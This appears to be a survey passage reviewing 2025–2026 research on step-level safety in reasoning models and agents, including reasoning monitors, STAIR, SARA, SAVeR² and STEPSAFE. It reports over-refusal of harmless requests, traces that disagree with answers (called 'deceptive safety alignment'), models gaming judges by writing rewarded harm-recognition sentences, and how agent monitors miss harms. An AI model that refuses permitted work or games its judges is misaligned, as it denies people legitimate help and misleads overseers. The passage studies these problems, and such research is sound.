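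### Sound reasoning and harmless content

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, separate these two properties. *Content safety* concerns whether a model's output is harmful. *Reasoning safety*, as they define it, makes three demands on a trace:

- *Task fidelity*: the model works on the problem the user set, with all its conditions.
- *Inferential validity*: each step is logically coherent with the problem and the earlier steps.
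- *Process integrity*: the reasoning moves towards an answer without going in circles, wandering off or skipping necessary steps.

The team says that sound reasoning can still produce harmful content, and that its definition of safety doesn't cover such cases. "Safety" here is therefore closer to reliability.

The examples of the six listed error types all come from one school math problem. Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The question is how many she sold altogether, and the answer is 72.

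| Error type | Demand it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Task fidelity | Reads "half as many" as twice as many and answers 144 |
| Logical fallacy | Inferential validity | Finds 24 for May, then argues that the total must halve too |
| Calculation error | Inferential validity | 48 + 24 = 62 |
| Reasoning loop | Process integrity | Keeps checking that 24 × 2 = 48 and never answers |
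| Goal deviation | Process integrity | Turns to the history of the paper clip and doesn't return |
| Premature conclusion | Process integrity | Answers 96 without any steps |

The false identity in the cosine solution would be a "logical fallacy", the team's label for applying an invalid rule. The team calls misapplying a valid rule a "calculation error".

Their monitor is a general model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main tests, with the six definitions in its prompt. While the solver is still writing, the monitor reads each new step along with the problem and all earlier steps. If it finds an error, it names the type, quotes the faulty words and briefly explains what is wrong, and software stops the solver. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true", so that the monitor doesn't flag exploration as an error.

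Three doctoral students marked the first faulty step in each of the 600 test traces, and they agreed closely. The table gives the percentage of traces in which each checker found that step. The PRM is the Qwen team's 7B model.

| Error type | Monitor | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 92 | 78 |
| Logical fallacy | 77 | 58 |
| Calculation error | 95 | 84 |
| Reasoning loop | 97 | 92 |
| Goal deviation | 97 | 88 |
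| Premature conclusion | 94 | 46 |
| All | 92 | 74 |

Both checkers did relatively badly on logical fallacies, where each sentence can sound reasonable even though the inference is wrong. The PRM did worst on premature conclusions, because it can't score a step that was skipped.

The overall figure of 92% probably overstates the monitor's performance, because two thirds of the test traces came from adversarial prompts, which tend to produce obvious errors. With one kind of adversarial prompt, 92% of the errors were goal deviations. In the traces without adversarial prompts, logical fallacies and calculation errors were the most common, and the monitor missed almost a quarter of the fallacies.

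The comparison with the PRM isn't quite fair either, because the PRM was trained on mathematics and many of the test traces were about other subjects. The monitor's prompt also included the annotators' definitions. Without them, Gemini found the right step in only 59% of the traces and GPT-5.5 in 73%, although a Qwen model still reached 89%. Some of the benefit must come from telling the monitor what the annotators counted as an error, such as giving an answer with no working.

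The monitor raised few false alarms. It flagged 2% of the sound solutions from ProcessBench and 6% of those from BIG-Bench Mistake, compared with 4% and 41% for the PRM. GPT-4o's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed at about 82% with the monitor but fell to 72% with the PRM.

The monitor also worked well against adversarial prompts. One kind led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer 89% of the time, and the monitor cut this to 0.5%. But that figure doesn't include cases where the monitor stopped the solver and the user got no answer. The tests used prompts designed to cause wrong answers or waste computation, so they don't show whether the monitor helps with harmful requests. The monitor also needs the raw trace, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide.

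### STAIR: valuing steps by how safely they end

In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used step values to train models to give harmless answers. They wanted a model to work through the risks of a request before deciding whether to help. Only asking their main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to reason step by step slightly lowered its safety score.

They therefore had GPT-4o write reasoned answers to almost 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful, and trained Llama to imitate the format. Llama then generated its own training data with a tree search:

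1. From a promising point in a partial response, the model writes four candidates for the next step.
2. The search picks one of them, and the model continues from there to a final answer.
3. The same model rates that answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. A formula turns the two ratings into a reward, and the search uses it to update the value of every step on the path.
5. The search repeats this 200 times, favouring steps with high values but also trying neglected ones.

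The reward is

R = S·H + 2S,

where S is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, and H is the helpfulness rating, rescaled from a range of 1 to 5 to a range of −1 to 1. Suppose someone asks for help with a fraud. A polite refusal with a helpfulness rating of 2 has H = −0.5, so its reward is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. Detailed instructions with a rating of 5 have H = 1 and S = −1, so their reward is −1 − 2 = −3.

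The formula equals S × (H + 2), and H + 2 always lies between 1 and 3, so the reward is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one, because more helpful instructions for committing fraud, for example, do more harm.

A step's value is the average reward of the answers it led to. If three of four attempts from a step end in the refusal and one ends in the instructions, the value is (3 × 1.5 − 3) / 4, or about 0.38. If all four attempts from an alternative step end in the refusal, its value is 1.5.

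Like a Monte Carlo label, this value scores a step by the final answers it leads to. But the reward comes from the model's own rating of the final answer, without an answer key, and the procedure doesn't check whether the step itself is true or harmless. If the model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, it may rate the instructions as safe. Their reward then becomes 3 instead of −3, and the search favours the steps that led to them.

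The next stage trains the model on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same earlier steps, their values differ clearly, and the better one has a high enough value. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

−log σ( β log(p₊/q₊) − β log(p₋/q₋) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the better and the worse step, q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better step becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The team repeated the search and the training three times, with new data each time.

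The safety scores come from StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how far each reply complied, on a scale from 0 for full compliance to 1 for none. The table averages the scores for two kinds of adversarial prompt. AlpacaEval gives the model ordinary instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its replies to GPT-4's.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
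|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 25.6% |
| Original, prompted to reason | 0.38 | 22.0% |
| After imitating reasoned answers | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| After one round of step training | 0.70 | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |

Only a small part of this improvement is clearly due to judging steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the same number of pairs of whole answers from the same search trees, one round reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for step-level pairs. Learning to write out a risk analysis had a much larger effect. So did repeating the process, since a single round that used all the prompts at once reached only 0.73.

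The team also trained a PRM on 70,000 pairs from the search trees, including partial and complete responses. Searching with it raised the StrongReject score to 0.94, about the same as that of Claude 3.5, a leading model of the time. Best-of-N and beam search each added about 0.06. Since best-of-N scores only complete responses, the results don't show a clear benefit from scoring steps while the model is writing.

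### When the trace and the answer disagree

STAIR rates only final answers, so a trace could contain a harmful plan even if the final answer is a refusal. That is a problem if the user can read the trace. Such a plan would also suggest that the model may have refused without detecting the danger.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often this happens. They judged the trace and the answer separately for each response to a harmful request. A trace counts as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harm and refuses, stops or redirects because of it, or if a safety classifier labels the whole trace harmless. The classifier also judges the answer. The *mismatch rate* is the percentage of responses in which only one of the two is safe.

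| Model | StrongReject, ordinary prompts | StrongReject, adversarial prompts | SafeChain, ordinary prompts | SafeChain, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-Llama3-8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen2-14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

The team calls a mismatch between reasoning and answer "deceptive safety alignment", but the measurement doesn't test for an intention to deceive. A model that sketches a harmful plan in a readable trace and then refuses hasn't hidden the plan, and may simply have reached the refusal late in its reasoning.

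Their study of the models' internal activity fits this simpler explanation. In the three models examined, activity differed more between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer than just before the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards only final answers. That is plausible, but this part of the study didn't compare models trained with different rewards. The team also made the models skip their reasoning when measuring activity before the answer, so that measurement doesn't capture what the reasoning contributed.

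A low mismatch rate doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a model with only harmful traces and harmful answers would score zero. For example, adversarial prompts barely changed DeepSeek-Qwen2-14B's mismatch rate on StrongReject, but the share of safe answers fell from 61% to 54%, and the share of traces that recognised the harm fell from 66% to 33%. The measure can also be too lenient, because one good sentence makes a trace count as safe, whatever the other sentences contain.

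Three people checked 100 of that model's responses to ordinary prompts, and their majority judgment agreed with the automatic method on 92. The method had found no mismatch in 82 responses, an unsafe trace with a safe answer in 13, and a safe trace with an unsafe answer in five. Those five would matter most to users, because the model recognised the danger and helped anyway.

### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

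To reduce mismatches, Zhou and colleagues developed SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards both parts of a response. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × C × E + ½ × A,

where C and A are a reward model's safety scores for the whole trace and the answer, and E measures how early the model recognises the harm. If the trace has N sentences and k of them come before the first one that recognises the harm, E is 1 − k/N. If no sentence does, E is 0.

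Suppose a trace has 20 sentences, and the model first identifies the user's planned fraud in the sixth. Then k is 5 and E is 0.75. If C is 0.8 and A is 1, the total reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A model that refuses without identifying the fraud gets at most 0.5. For a harmless request, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

The team trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and compared SARA with RECAP, a method that rewards only the answer. The adversarial prompts are from StrongReject and the ordinary ones are from SafeChain. The figures below are percentages.

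| Model and training | Adversarial: trace recognises harm | Adversarial: safe answer | Adversarial: mismatch | Ordinary: trace recognises harm | Ordinary: safe answer | Ordinary: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 53.4 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 15.0 |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 | 71.0 | 98.8 | 3.7 |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 95.4 | 3.6 |
| 14B, original | 32.9 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 20.2 |
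| 14B, RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 19.5 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 4.2 |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 15.3 | 80.4 | 95.0 | 5.4 |

SARA reduced mismatches under adversarial prompts, halving them in the 8B model. Under ordinary prompts, rewarding the answer alone had already removed most mismatches. In all four comparisons, SARA's answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's, by two to three points. These gaps may not be meaningful, since the classifier disagreed with people on five of the 100 answers they checked. But the comparisons give no evidence that rewarding the trace makes answers safer than rewarding the answers directly.

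The trace does affect the answer, though. After training only on the safety of its whole trace, the 8B model answered 99.4% of adversarial prompts safely, the same as with RECAP. Rewarding only the early recognition of harm, the part of SARA that applies to individual sentences, gave 93.3%. With ordinary prompts, the figures were 97.4% for the whole trace and 87.4% for early recognition. A model can evidently learn to write that a request is harmful without always answering safely.

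Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward the agreement between trace and answer directly. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful request on four points, and the total reward is the sum of the grades:

- whether the trace assesses the safety of the request
- whether the trace and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the safety analysis in the trace agrees with the answer
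- whether the answer offers constructive advice along with the refusal.

To make the grading more consistent, another model writes guidelines in advance for each request, such as which harmful details to look for. The grades apply to the whole trace, so this isn't strictly step-level checking.

On a 7B DeepSeek model, the team tested what each reward contributed by leaving it out. The first two columns give the percentage of safe answers on StrongReject and on WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests. The last column gives a combined score for traces and answers on a test called Beyond Safe Answers.

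| Rewards used in training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Beyond Safe Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 |
| Without the safety assessment | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 |
| Without harmless content | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 |
| Without agreement | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 |

Here, rewarding the trace and its agreement with the answer seems to make answers safer, by five to nine points. This supports trace rewards more than the SARA results do. But removing one reward from a combination is a different test from comparing the combination with a good answer-only method.

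Sun and colleagues' comparison with simpler training suggests that their method mainly improves the reasoning traces. On Beyond Safe Answers, the 7B model answered 98.8% of requests safely when trained using GRPO with a single reward for a safe response, and 98.9% when trained with their method, which uses four rewards. The share of traces with sound safety reasoning was 27% with the single reward and 78% with the four. On StrongReject without adversarial prompts, their method scored 99.0% and GRPO 92.0%, but another standard algorithm with a single reward reached 98.4%.

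DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, changed similarly. Its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of its traces with sound safety reasoning rose from 38% to 73%.

### Stopping an agent in time

When an AI agent sends an email or deletes a file, the step itself can do harm, so a check on the finished work comes too late to prevent it. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each action an agent proposes, along with the actions before it, and decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The monitor judges the agent's actions instead of its private reasoning.

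The training data mark three moments in every harmful run. Suppose an agent has to send a client a sales report. At step 4, it copies customers' home addresses into the draft, which is the first visible sign of risk. At step 6, it uploads the draft to a folder outside the company, which breaks the company's rules. At step 7, it emails the link to the client, so this is the last chance to prevent the harm. The reward for each decision depends on when the monitor makes it:

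| Moment | Steps in the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk yet | 1–3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken | 4–5 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The action that breaks the rule | 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule broken, last chance still to come | None | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training compares each decision only with other decisions at the same point in the same run. If four sampled responses at step 4 are ask, stop, continue and continue, and asking scores 1 while the other three average −0.5, then asking has an advantage of 1.5. A mistake at step 7 can't count against the correct decision to ask, as it could if one reward covered the entire run.

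The effect of this change was modest. When the same 4B model was trained with a reward for the entire run, the resulting monitor missed 31.5% of the harms and left 73.4% of the safe runs alone. With the new method, it missed fewer harms (26.4%) but also left fewer safe runs alone (70.1%). A simpler form of step-level training produced a monitor that missed 34.8% of the harms, more than with the whole-run reward. Rewarding individual steps is therefore not enough unless they are compared fairly.

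The table compares the finished monitors with others on five sets of agent tasks. A monitor misses a harm if it doesn't intervene by the last step at which it could prevent that harm.

| Monitor | Harms missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| StepSafe, 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
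| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG miss very few harms because they interrupt most runs, safe or not. StepSafe has the best balance between catching harms and avoiding false alarms among the open monitors, but Claude Sonnet 5 catches about as many harms as the 8B version of StepSafe with fewer than half as many false alarms.

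If only 100 of 10,000 runs were harmful, the 8B monitor would catch 78 of the harmful runs in time and interrupt about 2,500 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would also catch 78 but interrupt only about 1,100 safe runs.

### The cost of caution

Models trained for safety often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues found a lot of this *over-refusal*. The table shows the 7B model's average results across three sets of harmless requests and two sets of harmful ones.

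| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| Safety training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Safety training with harmless requests added | 22.3% | 96.1% |

In the last version, the model also earned rewards for recognising harmless requests and answering them well. This halved over-refusal, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it had before safety training. It refused 39% of the harmless requests in FalseReject, even though its additional training data came from the same collection.

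Rewarding the trace doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a difficult set of harmless requests, SARA raised the share that the 8B model answered from 68% to 91%, while RECAP left it almost unchanged at 67%. The 14B model answered 98% before training and 97% after SARA.

STAIR's results leave open whether the model became too cautious. After three rounds, Llama refused 99% of the requests it was given from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect exaggerated caution. But Zhang and colleagues used only the benchmark's harmful requests, which a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Llama's improved AlpacaEval scores show that it remained helpful with ordinary instructions, but these are an easier test than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

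Gu and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms in a monitor for agents by having it learn from them. When the monitor repeatedly stopped similar safe actions, it wrote a rule explaining why they were harmless. The team kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the similar violations. Training with feedback on only violations had lowered the share of safe runs the monitor left alone from 79.1% to 77.1%. Adding the rules raised it to 80.0%.

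The 4B monitor was also tested on 327 pairs of agent runs, each with one safe and one harmful run on the same task. It classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs and flagged both as harmful in 16.5%. When it flagged both, it may have been responding more to the subject of the task than to what the agent did.

Safety training can also make a model worse at solving problems. SAVeR² counters this by comparing two directions of change in the model's parameters, one that would improve safety and one that would improve reasoning. If the safety update g would harm reasoning, the method removes the part of it that points against the reasoning update h:

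g′ = g − (g·h / |h|²) h, when g·h is negative.

In two dimensions, suppose the reasoning direction h is (1, 0) and the safety update g is (−2, 3). Then g·h is −2, and removing the part of g that lies along h gives g′ = (0, 3). The new update still improves safety but no longer moves backwards along the reasoning direction.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability. Their proof covers only the first-order effect of each update, and their results are slightly less favourable than the claim. The 7B model's average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, and its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Leaving out the correction lowered that coding score by about another point and lowered a mathematics score from 93.1 to 90.6.

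### Models judging models

Most of these methods rely on a model to judge another model's work or its own. STAIR trained a model using the model's ratings of its own answers, but GPT-4o scored the StrongReject test, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the model rating itself highly. As in other kinds of self-critique, the model could still miss the same problems when rating answers as when writing them.

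SARA has a more direct conflict, because the same model that rewarded sentences for recognising harm also measured how often the trained models wrote them. A solver could learn to write whatever that judge rewards. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating the measurement on the 8B model with two judges not used in training. Under adversarial prompts, SARA's lead over RECAP was 17 points with the original judge and 15 and 18 with the new ones. Under ordinary prompts, it was 2 points with the original judge and 3 and −3 with the new ones. The improvement in traces therefore looks real under adversarial prompts but may not be under ordinary ones.

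Agreement among judges can't show whether a trace is faithful. A sentence that recognises the harm may have led the model to refuse, or the model may have been going to refuse anyway and included the sentence because it had learned that such sentences earn a reward. With early recognition alone, the traces improved more than the answers did, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

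GPT-5.6 Luna labeled StepSafe's training data, marking the signs of risk and the last chance to prevent harm. The 8B monitor performed almost exactly as well as Luna, missing 21.7% of harms against Luna's 21.0% and leaving 74.8% of safe runs alone against 74.9%. That is impressive for a small model that anyone can run, but the monitor may also have learned Luna's mistakes. Comparing the runs each model missed would help settle this.
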